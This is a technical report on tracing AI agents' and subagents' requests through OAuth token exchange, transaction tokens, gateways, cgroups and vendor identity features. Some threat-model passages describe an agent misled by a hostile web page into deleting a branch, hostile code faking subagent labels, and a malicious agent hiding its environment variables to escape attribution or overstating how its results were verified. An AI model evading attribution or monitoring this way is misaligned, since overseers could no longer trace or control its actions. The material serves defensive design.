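A monitor may be able to trace a script to the subagent that ran it, but its records stay on the agent's machine. If the script's request reaches the code repository through a gateway or a tool server, the repository can check only that program's certificate, which doesn't show who asked it to send the request, so the request has to carry any information about the developer, her agent or its subagents.

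### The confused deputy

Losing track of the earlier senders can also lead a service to allow requests it should refuse. Suppose three agents use the same MCP server to work with the repository, and the server's own token lets it change any project. One of the agents only needs to read documentation, but a hostile web page misleads it into asking the server to delete a branch. The server sends the request with its own token, and the repository allows it because the server has permission to delete branches.

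Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its broad authority for a caller who doesn't have that authority. The repository correctly authenticated the server and applied the server's permissions, but it needed to apply the documentation agent's.

The MCP server can trade the agent's token for a new one that works only at the repository and covers only the current task. This is safer than forwarding the agent's token, which the server could also use for anything else the agent is allowed to do. It is also safer than having the server keep its own list of what each agent may do, because every tool server would then need such a list, and a mistake in any of them would expose the repository.

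### Token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give an application access to a service without giving it their password. An authorization server that the service trusts issues the application an access token, which the application sends with its requests. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, IETF RFC 8693) defines a way to trade one token for another.

To get a new token, a program sends the authorization server an existing one, called the subject token, which identifies the person or program on whose behalf it is asking. It can also send a second existing token, called the actor token, which identifies whoever will use the new token. The program can also name the service it wants to reach and the scope it needs, which is a list of permitted kinds of access.

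The new token can represent impersonation, where it identifies only the developer as the subject, or delegation, where it also identifies the agent as the actor. The repository can see that the agent is acting for the developer only with delegation. A request without an actor token can only produce an impersonation token. Even when the request includes an actor token, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token identifies the actor, so an organisation that wants agents to appear in its logs has to configure that policy.

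Suppose the coding agent already has a token that lets it act for the developer, and it hands part of the work to subagent B:

1. The runtime gives B a token that only the authorization server accepts, so B can't use it at the repository.
2. B sends this as the subject token, with its own workload credential as the actor token.
3. The authorization server verifies both tokens and decides whether B may act for the developer.
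4. The authorization server issues a new token for the repository.

The contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://repo.example.com",
  "exp": 1791331500,
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "scope": "branch:write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-b",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coding-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Each named item in a token is a claim. The first three give the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. The top-level "sub" claim identifies the subject, the developer. The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, B, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the coding agent. If B started another subagent and that subagent made its own exchange, the outer "act" claim would name the new subagent, and B and the coding agent would each move one level deeper.

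### Earlier actors don't count towards access

According to Jones and colleagues, a service must base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". The repository can therefore record that the coding agent delegated the work to B, but it must not refuse B's request for that reason.

Nested actors therefore don't solve the confused deputy problem by themselves. When the MCP server exchanges the documentation agent's token, the server becomes the current actor and the agent moves to the nested position, where the repository must ignore it. So the authorization server has to limit the new token to what the documentation agent was allowed to do.

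The same applies when an administrator discovers that an attacker controls an agent. The authorization server can refuse further exchanges for the agent, but tokens that its subagents already have normally keep working until they expire. Under the RFC, an exchange doesn't create a close link between the old token and the new one, and each implementation decides whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the backend token in the RFC's example lasts one minute.

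The "may_act" claim names a party that may act for the subject, so the authorization server can check the claim before issuing a token. The RFC also warns that if the server doesn't authenticate the program requesting an exchange, anyone who steals a token can use it to get others.

The RFC leaves much of the chain's format and handling open. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the RFC has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain across exchanges. For example, it doesn't specify what to do when the same actor appears twice in a chain. If a runtime and its subagent share the name "coding-agent", a chain with that name twice could mean that one agent delegated to another, or that one agent exchanged its token twice.

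### Kagenti and AuthBridge

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that combines token exchange with SPIFFE certificates, the workload credentials that SPIRE issues. It uses Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents, and Keycloak, an open-source authorization server. In Red Hat's example, a user called Alice asks an agent called summarizer-tech to read a document:

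1. Alice signs in through Keycloak and receives a token.
2. She chooses summarizer-tech, and her request goes to a service that handles requests for all the agents.
3. AuthBridge, a proxy in front of that service, intercepts the request and exchanges Alice's token for one that identifies both her and the agent.
4. The agent service sends the new token to the document service over a connection on which both services present SPIFFE certificates.
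5. The document service checks Keycloak's signature and queries a policy engine, which allows only what both Alice and the agent may access.

In the demonstration, Alice can access engineering and finance documents. If she used another agent, reviewer-ops, which can access engineering and administration documents, the request could reach only engineering documents. An agent's name gives it no permissions, so a newly deployed agent called summarizer-everything can't read anything until an administrator adds it to the policy.

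The certificate identifies the agent service, and the token identifies the agent and the user. Red Hat argues that a compromised service can't forge a token, and that someone with a stolen token can't get past the certificate check. This protects well against outsiders, but it doesn't stop the agent service from sending summarizer-tech's token with a request that another agent made, because both agents' requests use the same certificate. Kagenti can give agents their own SPIFFE identities where the deployment supports it, which would make such a mix-up easier to detect.

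Red Hat's token also reverses the RFC's roles. It puts the agent in "sub" and Alice in "act", so a service that followed the RFC would treat Alice as acting for the agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that different types of token have no consistent way to represent delegated actors. His draft proposes a common structure that also states each actor's entity type. A service that receives tokens from several companies could compare their chains only if those companies agreed on such a structure.

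The demonstration doesn't yet cover services that use their own kinds of credentials, such as GitHub and Amazon's cloud storage. Red Hat calls this the "last mile" problem and leaves it for a later post. The gap is important for coding agents because the chain is lost if a gateway has to replace the delegation token with an ordinary API key. Red Hat doesn't promise to turn the demonstration into a supported product.

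IBM Research describes a similar design in a talk abstract, which reports no tests. The design extends SPIRE's workload checks to give each agent an identity, and uses Keycloak to track the user through long sequences of nested requests. A gateway between the agents and their MCP tools applies the access policy and keeps the audit record. IBM aims to trace every action to the code that carried it out and the user who approved it, but that would not identify which of several subagents running the same code was responsible.

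### Transaction tokens

A request may pass through several internal services after it reaches the repository. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a way to keep the original details with it. In their design, the service that receives the outside request exchanges its access token for a transaction token, which every later service passes on unchanged. Such a token might include:

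```
"aud":    "repo.example"
"txn":    "97053963-771d"
"sub":    "developer-1842"
"req_wl": "front-door.repo.example"
"scope":  "branch.update"
"tctx":   { "project": "web-shop", "branch": "fix-test" }
```

The "txn" claim is a unique number for the transaction, which investigators can use to match log entries from all the services. The "req_wl" claim identifies the workload that requested the token. The "tctx" claim contains details that must stay the same throughout the transaction, such as the branch name, which a compromised service in the middle can't change without invalidating the signature.

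A transaction token is better at recording where a request started than which services it passed through. If an entry service passes a request to a build service, which passes it to a storage service, the token's "req_wl" field still names the entry service, so the storage service has to identify the build service from the connection. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid services from using a transaction token to prove their own identity, so each service also needs its own credential.

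A company could use the same method for its agents by issuing a transaction token for each task. Its internal services could then group all the requests for one task, even if several subagents sent them. But the services couldn't use the token to tell the subagents apart, because all the subagents would pass on the same one.

A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, such as a single company's systems, so a request to another company needs a different token. A workload that starts a task without an incoming token may name the subject, such as a user, in unsigned text when it requests a transaction token. The issuing service authenticates the workload and decides whether it may make such requests, but it may have no independent evidence that the workload named the right subject.

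*Transaction Tokens* is a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group and had reached its twelfth version, numbered 11, in July 2026.

### Tying a token to a key

Anyone who copies a transaction token can use it until it expires, which should be within minutes. A service can refuse a transaction number it has already seen, but this is difficult when several copies of the service don't share their records. Ordinary bearer tokens have the same weakness, and an agent's token may pass through logs, shared folders and tool servers where another program could copy it.

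Proof of possession makes a copied token useless without a private key. A common OAuth method, called DPoP, works as follows:

1. B creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign its request for a token.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of B's public key in the token.
3. For each request to the repository, B signs a short message containing the request's method and address, the time and a unique number.
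4. The repository checks that the public key matches the hash in the token and that the signature is valid.

Another method ties the token to the certificate that B uses for its encrypted connection.

The signature shows that the sender could use the current actor's key. The coding agent, listed as an earlier actor, doesn't sign anything, so the repository must rely on the authorization server for that part of the chain. The March 2026 edition of *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* specifies how to apply key binding to earlier actors as well as the current one.

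### A signed record for each step

Rampalli (2026), in *PEDIGREE*, goes further and has each agent sign the authority it gives to the next. Each subagent gets its own signed token, in these steps:

1. The parent checks that its own token is still valid.
2. It chooses some or all of its own permissions for the child.
3. It generates or receives a public key for the child.
4. It adds its own token's identifier to the list of the child's ancestors.
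5. It signs the child's token with its private key.

A service must then verify the signature on every token in the chain. For a subagent three layers below the main agent, that means four tokens. It must also check that each child has no more authority than its parent:

```
For every action and every resource:
  if the child's policy permits the action,
  the parent's policy must permit it too.
```

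For example, a parent that can read and write project files can let a child read them, but it can't add permission to send email. The child's token can't outlast the parent's. If an administrator cancels the parent's token, all its descendants' tokens become invalid. Earlier steps in the chain therefore affect access in a way that RFC 8693 doesn't allow.

The operator also sets a ceiling, a policy that applies to every agent. A service allows an action only if both the agent's own policy and the ceiling permit it, so even if a parent gives its children too much authority, they can't exceed the operator's limits.

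When a token crosses from one company to another, it is especially useful for the receiver to be able to check for itself that each step narrowed the authority passed on. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that often only the issuer's policy stops a later step from having more authority than an earlier one. The receiving company then has to trust a policy it can't inspect. According to Rampalli, a rival proposal called AAuth explicitly rejects the aim of narrowing authority at each step.

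Narrowing limits each action separately, so it doesn't limit the total. A parent that may make purchases of up to $100 can give the same permission to 20 children. Each purchase passes the check, but together they could cost $2,000. Rampalli criticises another proposal, AIP, for leaving total budgets to the software that manages the agents. His own formula for combining the agent's policy with the ceiling also covers only a single action and resource.

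Another problem is that the draft defines the list of ancestors as token identifiers, but one verification step compares the entries with agents' names, so two developers could implement the check differently. PEDIGREE is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and no working group had adopted it when Rampalli published the first version in April 2026. That version was set to expire on 27 October 2026. Rampalli lists an implementation in Go from his own company.

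### What a valid chain leaves open

Suppose the repository receives a request with a valid chain from the developer through the coding agent to subagent B, and a signature from B's key. This evidence shows that authority passed along the chain and that the sender could use B's key, but not that B sent the request, because the coding agent helped create the evidence and may have kept B's key or given it to another subagent.

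| What happened | What the repository sees | What the agents' machine could show |
| :- | :- | :- |
| B sent the request | A valid chain ending in B | A connection from B's cgroup |
| The runtime generated B's key, kept a copy and sent the request itself | A valid chain ending in B | A connection from the runtime's cgroup |
| The runtime gave B's key and token to another subagent with its own process | A valid chain ending in B | A connection from the other subagent's cgroup |
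| The runtime used B's key and token for subagent A, a conversation in its own process | A valid chain ending in B | A connection from the runtime's cgroup, which doesn't separate A from the main agent |

Neither signatures at every step nor narrower permissions would help the repository distinguish these cases. PEDIGREE also records each action's outcome in a signed completion block, but the agent that carried out the action signs it. One field can record whether the result was self-reported or verified by a tool, another agent or a person. The agent fills in this field, so a hostile agent could claim stronger verification than took place.

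Two checks on the agents' machine would strengthen the link to B. First, B's own process can generate the key, and the authorization server can require an actor token that SPIRE issued only after checking B's user account. This shows that the key's first holder was a process running under B's account. Second, a gateway on the host can compare the token's current actor with the cgroup that opened the connection, which can detect that the key has moved to a process in another cgroup. A mismatch isn't always a sign of an attack, since B may have asked the runtime to send the request for it.

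These checks depend on the kernel and on keeping B's memory and files separate from those of other subagents. If the gateway forwards the request to the repository without recording the result of its comparison, the repository still has only the chain.

### Software and instances at the IETF

OAuth was built around applications, and a client identifier usually represents the software rather than a particular running copy. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a working-group draft, proposes using a web address as the identifier, so that an authorization server can look up an application that never registered with it. This would make new agent products easier to recognise, but it would not distinguish between running copies that share an address.

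*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that an independent component check an agent and give the authorization server an identifier for that instance, along with details of its platform, model and runtime environment. It also has rules for including subagents in the chain. A related draft, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026), puts the instance's identity in the actor token, so the application can keep its existing client identifier. Both are individual drafts.

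The OAuth working group held several online meetings in September 2026 to examine whether its long-standing assumptions suit software that acts with less human involvement. Heather Flanagan, a consultant who follows digital identity standards, cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that the group hasn't accepted a proposal just because it has discussed it.

In November, at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, the group that works on workload identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that they discussed the difference between the identity of a piece of software and the identity of one running instance, two things OAuth's developers had not always distinguished. She uses the example of an agent that creates a subagent and asks what a service dealing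 with the subagent needs to know. In her view, not every service needs to know everything about the chain.

According to the IETF's notes from WIMSE's July meeting, Brian Campbell, an editor of the token exchange standard, saw OAuth as the system for requests from outside a trust domain and WIMSE as the one for requests inside it. A subagent that calls internal tools and outside services would need both.

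Another session at IETF 127 covered a proposal called *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Kühlewind (2026) argues in it that existing logs and authorization systems each record part of what an agent does, but have no common way to connect the user's intent, the delegation chain and the resulting actions across organisations. The proposed work includes a shared format for audit records and a way to pass audit information with requests.

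In a mailing-list reply to the proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. Handling these mixed chains could be the hardest part in practice. If a tool server accepts an OAuth token and then calls the repository with an API key, an investigator can match entries in the two logs only if they share some other value, such as a transaction number.

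The IETF declined Kühlewind's first request for a session in July 2026, then scheduled a "birds of a feather" session for November, the kind it uses to decide whether a subject needs a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions and set aside 30 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. Its topics included privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and three uses, one of which was auditing agents that set up a company's cloud services.

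### What agent identifiers reveal about people

Flanagan's main objection is about the privacy of the people behind the agents. Someone might ask an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline, the hotel and the payment company each need a small part of this information. If all three receive the same identifier for the agent or the user, they could combine their records and learn the rest.

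Web tracking already creates this risk, but an agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history, including what the person wanted, their limits and which decisions they would delegate. Some services also have a commercial reason to want this information, because an agent that compares prices for its users may never show them an advertisement. Flanagan points out that a service can often check that an agent has authority without knowing who gave it.

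One answer is for the authorization server to give the same person a different name at each service, such as "user-71c4" at the airline and "user-08fa" at the hotel, and keep the connection between them in its own records. Jones and colleagues already recommend including only the necessary information in a token, and note that this may mean an anonymous or pseudonymous user. The agent and subagents would also need different names and keys at each service, because two services that see the same public key can tell that they are dealing with the same agent. The permanent identifiers in Carleton's proposal would carry the same risk if a platform used the same one at every service.

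A request can also carry less of the chain. Prasad and colleagues define versions that disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. One reason to choose a shorter version is that, under RFC 8693, services may not use earlier actors in access decisions. A service therefore needs those actors only for its records, and a transaction number may be enough for that. During an investigation, the authorization server's operator could use the number to find the full chain.

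Both methods reduce what the services learn and give the authorization server's operator more control. The operator can still see every exchange, so it could track people itself, and an investigator needs its cooperation to find out who was behind a request. Services may still be able to match requests by their timing or content, even when the names and keys differ. An employer may reasonably keep full chains for its own systems and identify only the current actor to outside services. A person using an agent for private errands has more to lose from a detailed chain, and an airline selling them a ticket seldom needs to know which subagent found it.

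## How does an enforcement layer put these signals together?

The code repository can log only what reaches it. The kernel's record of subagent B's script stays on the agents' machine, and a delegation token doesn't show which process used it. A gateway on that machine can connect the record to the token, as long as the script has no other route to the repository.

The design below uses four components, all outside the container. A launcher starts the runtime and its subagents, and the gateway forwards their requests. SPIRE issues workload credentials, and an authorization server issues tokens. Code in the container can't alter these components or write to the cgroup tree.

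### Subagent B's request from start to finish

1. The developer signs in and starts the agent. The authorization server issues a token that lets the coding agent act for her, and the gateway keeps this token outside the container. The launcher starts the runtime in its own cgroup as part of session 17.
2. The runtime asks the launcher for a subagent that may update the branch fix-test. This request arrives through the runtime's own socket, so the launcher can tell which session it came from.
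3. The launcher creates a user account, a cgroup and a socket for B, and records that they belong to B. It then starts B in the new cgroup, where B can reach its own socket but not the runtime's.
4. B runs its script, which sends an ordinary request through B's socket without any credential.
5. The gateway gets a pidfd for the script and uses it to find the script's cgroup. It checks that the cgroup and the socket both belong to B.
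6. The gateway gets B's workload credential from SPIRE. It exchanges this and the coding agent's token for a new token, with the developer as the subject, B as the current actor and the coding agent as an earlier actor.
7. The gateway adds a transaction number and a signed note of the evidence it used, then forwards the request.
8. The repository checks the gateway's certificate, the token and the note. It then updates the branch and writes a log entry.

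The log entry might contain:

| Field | Value | Evidence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User | developer@example.com | Token from the authorization server |
| Agent | coding-agent | Earlier actor in the same token |
| Subagent | subagent-b | Socket and cgroup, which the gateway compared |
| Session | session-17 | Launcher's record |
| Transaction | 97053963-771d | Number from the gateway |
| Action | Update branch fix-test | Repository's own record |

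In step 6, the gateway could check a credential instead of getting one. B would hold its own key and token and sign the request, and the gateway would confirm that the token's current actor matched the cgroup. An attacker who took over the gateway couldn't forge B's signature. But the script would have to support delegation tokens, and most ordinary programs that agents run don't. If the gateway gets the credential instead, any program will work, but the gateway can act as any subagent on the machine.

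### Subagent A's request

Subagent A runs in the runtime's process, so the launcher doesn't start it, and it has no cgroup, socket or user account of its own. When A uses a built-in tool to read a file from the repository, the request reaches the gateway from the runtime's process, through the runtime's socket. The gateway can confirm that the request came from session 17, but only the runtime can add the name "subagent A".

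If the gateway requested a token with A as the current actor, the authorization server would sign a name that nobody had checked. The two subagents' log entries could look equally convincing while resting on different evidence:

| Fact | Evidence for B | Evidence for A |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The developer | Authorization server's token | Authorization server's token |
| The session | Launcher's record | Launcher's record |
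| The sending process | Kernel's record of the script | Kernel's record of the runtime |
| The subagent's name | Launcher's record, matched to the socket and cgroup | Runtime's word |
| Whether the main agent or another conversation started it | Runtime's word | Runtime's word |
| The task it received | Runtime's word | Runtime's word |

Even B's entry depends on the runtime for part of its history. The launcher can identify the runtime as the process that requested B, but the main agent and A both run in that process, so only the runtime can identify which of them made the request.

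The runtime's label for A is still fairly good evidence even if A's model has been misled. A hostile web page can change what the model asks for, but not the label, because the runtime adds it in ordinary code. The label becomes unreliable if hostile code can alter the runtime's memory or files, which a shell command running under the runtime's own account may be able to do. Running A's commands under a different account reduces this risk.

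The gateway can also use the label to restrict A's access. If A may only read, the gateway can refuse a write that the runtime labels as A's, but it will allow the same write if the runtime labels it as the main agent's. An administrator who needs the restriction to hold even if the runtime is compromised should start A as a separate process, with its own cgroup and socket, as the launcher did for B.

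### Where the layer sits

The runtime has the best information about conversations, because it can match each tool call to the conversation that requested it. The host has the best information about processes, and the repository can determine what a request would change. In the example, the runtime therefore supplies labels, the gateway identifies the caller, and the repository makes the final access decision.

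Amazon Web Services (AWS) also leaves access decisions to the services that hold the data, rather than to the agent. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes the AWS design for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. Sales and finance employees use the same agent to look up customers. Each employee's sign-in token includes their department, and AgentCore checks the token before the request reaches the agent. AgentCore can then pass these details to other services. A database returns only records for that department, while Salesforce applies its own sharing rules.

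The document search in this design is weaker because it filters results by department in the application layer. AWS recommends separate document collections, each with its own access policy, for customers who need stricter isolation.

This design can stop a misled agent from giving finance records to a sales employee. It doesn't show which agent asked for a record, because two subagents working for the same employee have the same access. The services would need something like the gateway's note to tell the subagents apart.

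In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a later version of the architecture mentioned earlier, Sharma and Shah (2026) object to checks that only filter the agent's output, because the agent may already have changed a file or contacted a server by the time the filter runs. They also point out that an ordinary trace can include every call without showing which calls belonged to a particular delegation. Their architecture sends a delegation identifier, its parent and the user's original intent along with the work, and uses kernel features such as cgroups for enforcement. It is a proposal, with no measurements of how well it works.

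### Who may create a subagent's identity

Only the runtime receives the model's request for a new subagent, so it has to ask for one. It shouldn't also choose the subagent's identity, because hostile code that took over the runtime could then give a process the name of a subagent with wider access. The launcher should apply some rules of its own:

- It identifies the parent from the socket that the request came through, and ignores any name in the request.
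- It gives every subagent a new name and never reuses one.
- It gives the subagent no more access than its parent has, which Sharma and Shah require of every delegation.
- It limits how many subagents a session can start.
- It keeps B's socket open until B's cgroup is empty, because B's script may still be running after B exits.

Administrators can approve a type of agent in advance, since they can't approve each subagent by hand. Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and applications, supports this with agent identity blueprints, which Microsoft describes as the parent definitions from which individual agent identities are created. Administrators can list the identities created from a blueprint and revoke the blueprint's permissions. Each blueprint can have owners, who manage it technically, and sponsors, who are accountable for the agent's purpose. An organisation can let all its users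 create blueprints or limit this to certain roles.

The launcher could work the same way, with one blueprint for documentation readers and another for code editors. The runtime would request a type of subagent, and the launcher would create the subagent's name and attach that type's permissions.

### When signals disagree or are missing

Signals often disagree for ordinary reasons. Helper programs forward requests, short commands exit, and launchers restart. The gateway needs a rule for each case:

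| What the gateway finds | A harmless explanation | A suitable response |
| :- | :- | :- |
| B's token arrives through the runtime's socket | B asked the runtime to send the request | Allow only what both may do, and log both |
| B's cgroup opened the connection, but the runtime's cgroup sent the message | B passed its connection to the runtime | Ask the runtime to open its own connection |
| The script exited before the gateway looked it up | It was a short command | Get its last cgroup through the pidfd |
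| The launcher has no record of the cgroup | The launcher restarted and lost its records | Refuse changes, and log the subagent as unknown |
| The runtime names A, but a monitor links the command to the main agent | The monitor matched the command by its timing | Log both, and give no extra access to either |

The safest access rule is to allow only what every possible caller may do. If B may update fix-test and the runtime may update any branch, a request that could have come from either should be able to update only fix-test. The log should keep both names, because an investigator may later find evidence of which one made the request.

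When signals disagree about who sent a request, counting them is a poor way to decide. A session variable, a name in the request and an entry in the runtime's log may all identify the same sender, but if the runtime wrote all three, they are one piece of evidence. They shouldn't outweigh the kernel's record of which process sent the request.

Hostile code may be the reason a signal is missing. If the gateway accepted the runtime's label whenever the kernel lookup failed, code that could make the lookup fail might be able to choose its own label. The gateway should instead record the subagent as unknown and give the request only the access that everything in the container has.

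Strict rules will also refuse some legitimate requests. An administrator can first run the gateway in a mode that only logs disagreements, to find out which ordinary programs cause them.

Sharma and Shah suggest using a measure of confidence, based on the evidence, to decide whether the system should proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, use a fallback, ask a person or stop. They plan to define how to calculate it in a later document. This range of responses is useful for a gateway, which otherwise has to allow or refuse every doubtful request. A single score is less useful in the log because it doesn't show which signal was weak or missing.

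### Recording the evidence beside the name

Suppose three log entries all name "subagent-b". The gateway matched a socket and cgroup for the first, the runtime supplied the name for the second, and a monitor inferred it from timing for the third. Without a field recording this evidence, an investigator would probably treat all three alike. If someone later finds that the runtime mislabelled its subagents for a week, the field also shows which entries to recheck.

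The gateway should record the evidence for each fact separately. In B's log entry, the token supports the developer's name, and the socket and cgroup support B's. A single rating for the whole entry, such as "verified", would suggest that the gateway had checked everything equally well. The gateway should fill in the evidence field itself, because hostile code could otherwise describe its own claim as a kernel record.

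### Steele's demonstration

Aidan Steele, who writes about AWS, gives an example of such a field in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (December 2026). He considers agents that run on engineers' laptops and use AWS on the engineers' behalf. If a storage bucket goes missing, he wants the log to show whether an engineer or an agent caused it and, if it was an agent, which conversation the agent was in.

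His method starts with environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a program normally passes on to the programs it starts. Several coding agents store an identifier for the current conversation in one of these variables. Amp sets AMP_THREAD_ID, Claude Code sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID and Codex sets CODEX_THREAD_ID. A program that an agent starts can read these identifiers without special privileges.

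Steele built a command-line tool that supplies credentials for AWS and an identity provider, a service that signs tokens about users. They work together as follows:

1. When a program on the laptop needs AWS credentials, it runs Steele's tool.
2. The tool looks for signs of an agent, such as the session variables.
3. The tool connects to the identity provider over mutual TLS. Its private key is in the Mac's Secure Enclave, and only the signed tool can use it.
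4. The identity provider signs a token that identifies the user and includes the details about the agent.
5. AWS accepts the token and provides temporary credentials for a role, which is a set of permissions. The details then appear in CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests.

Steele says the arrival of App Attest on macOS 27 made the approach practical. He also wanted to stop agents from reading credentials the tool had saved on disk, so the tool encrypts them with another Secure Enclave key and ties the encryption to the role and the result of the agent check. As a result, it can't decrypt a person's saved credentials as if they were an agent's.

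The example log entry records a simple request in which the caller asks AWS which identity it is using. Its main fields are:

| Field | Value | What it identifies |
| :- | :- | :- |
| subject | aidan | The person |
| agent | amp | The agent software |
| agent_session | An Amp thread identifier | The conversation |
| device_serial | The laptop's serial number | The machine |
| agent_evidence | env | The kind of evidence for the agent |

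The value "env" means that the tool detected the agent from its environment variables. The tool's key could make the entry look more reliable than it is. The key shows that the signed tool reported the session, but the tool got the session identifier from whatever program started it, so even an unmodified tool can report a false identifier.

Steele says that "AI agent detection is best-effort." A malicious agent could start the tool without the variables and detach it from its parent process. He isn't trying to prevent this, because he regards engineers' laptops as only partly trusted and designed the system "more for improving operations, rather than locking things down". An AI wrote all the code, and Steele hasn't reviewed it closely. He presents the system as a simple demonstration of what is now possible.

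He also suggests an access policy that lets a person read certain files but refuses an agent working for that person. This would prevent many accidents. But if the policy assumes that a request with no agent variables comes from a person, an agent can gain access by hiding its variables. To restrict hostile code, the policy should instead require positive evidence that a person made the request. Steele mentions that the tool could use Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, for sensitive roles.

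In the running example, these variables would probably identify the session but not the subagent, since Claude Code's subagents share the main agent's session.

### What AWS's own records identify

Steele's demonstration uses a new form of trusted identity propagation, which AWS originally designed to pass an employee's identity between its services. According to AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview*, a request carries an identity context that specifies the requester, the service they want to use and the scope of access. The receiving service combines this context with the user's permissions to decide whether to allow the request.

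When an application uses this context to obtain a role, CloudTrail logs the user's identifier in the OnBehalfOf field, according to AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions*. AWS's sample record has a user identifier, the account's directory, and a credential identifier. These details show which employee a request was for, but not whether the employee or an agent made it. In Steele's log entry, the agent's details are in a separate field, transactionContext, and their reliability depends on the identity provider that supplied them.

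AWS used to have a separate context, sts:audit_context, that let services log a user's identity without using it for access decisions. It now recommends a single context for both purposes. This is simpler for developers, but it is another reason to label weak evidence, because an administrator might see an agent's name in the log and base an access policy on it without realising that the name came from an environment variable.

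### Accounts for agents on Windows

Microsoft is testing a separate Windows user account for each agent. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the agent works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop while the person keeps using the computer. Permission for one agent doesn't automatically apply to another. Agents can request access to six common folders, such as Documents and Downloads, and recent preview versions let the user set this access separately for each agent.

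The account distinguishes an agent's actions from the user's, which is one of Microsoft's stated goals. Microsoft also says that Windows attributes every action in the agent's workspace to a distinct agent identity. This attribution should work even for ordinary programs that weren't written for agents, since they normally inherit the account. The account is stronger evidence than an environment variable because an unprivileged program can't simply change its account.

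However, each account identifies an agent, so it can't be used to distinguish between subagents that the agent starts under it. Giving every subagent its own account would leave more accounts to clean up. Microsoft lists a known problem on some company-managed computers where profiles for agent accounts remain after the conversation closes.

The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Microsoft calls it a preview and says it is adding more security and privacy controls before releasing it broadly.

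### Directory and cloud identities

An Entra agent identity covers an agent's use of online services. Administrators can use Entra's sign-in and audit logs to investigate agents, including operations that an agent started or carried out. However, Microsoft says the activity log for Microsoft Graph, its interface to services such as email and files, doesn't separate agents from other identities. The log records a request from an agent identity as coming from an application, and a request from an agent's user account as coming from a user. An investigator has to match these entries with Entra's sign-in log to find out which came from agents.

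In AWS's AgentCore, an agent keeps the same workload identity when it moves between deployment environments or changes its type of credential, according to *Understanding workload identities*. This lasting identity is useful for managing the agent, but it doesn't by itself identify a particular running copy.

A newer AWS preview is closer to the launcher in the running example. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that the preview can distinguish agents that share one role. AWS bases each identity on attestation from the service that runs the workload. Customers can use these identities in access policies and find them in CloudTrail, and workloads can present them to outside services as SPIFFE credentials. The preview covers AgentCore and Amazon's Kubernetes service.

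AWS also announced a service called IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that the service will give every agent and subagent a verifiable identity. This could distinguish B from the main agent if B runs as its own workload. A has no workload of its own, so AWS would have to rely on the runtime to report A's identity accurately, unless AgentCore or a similar platform runs A's conversation itself.
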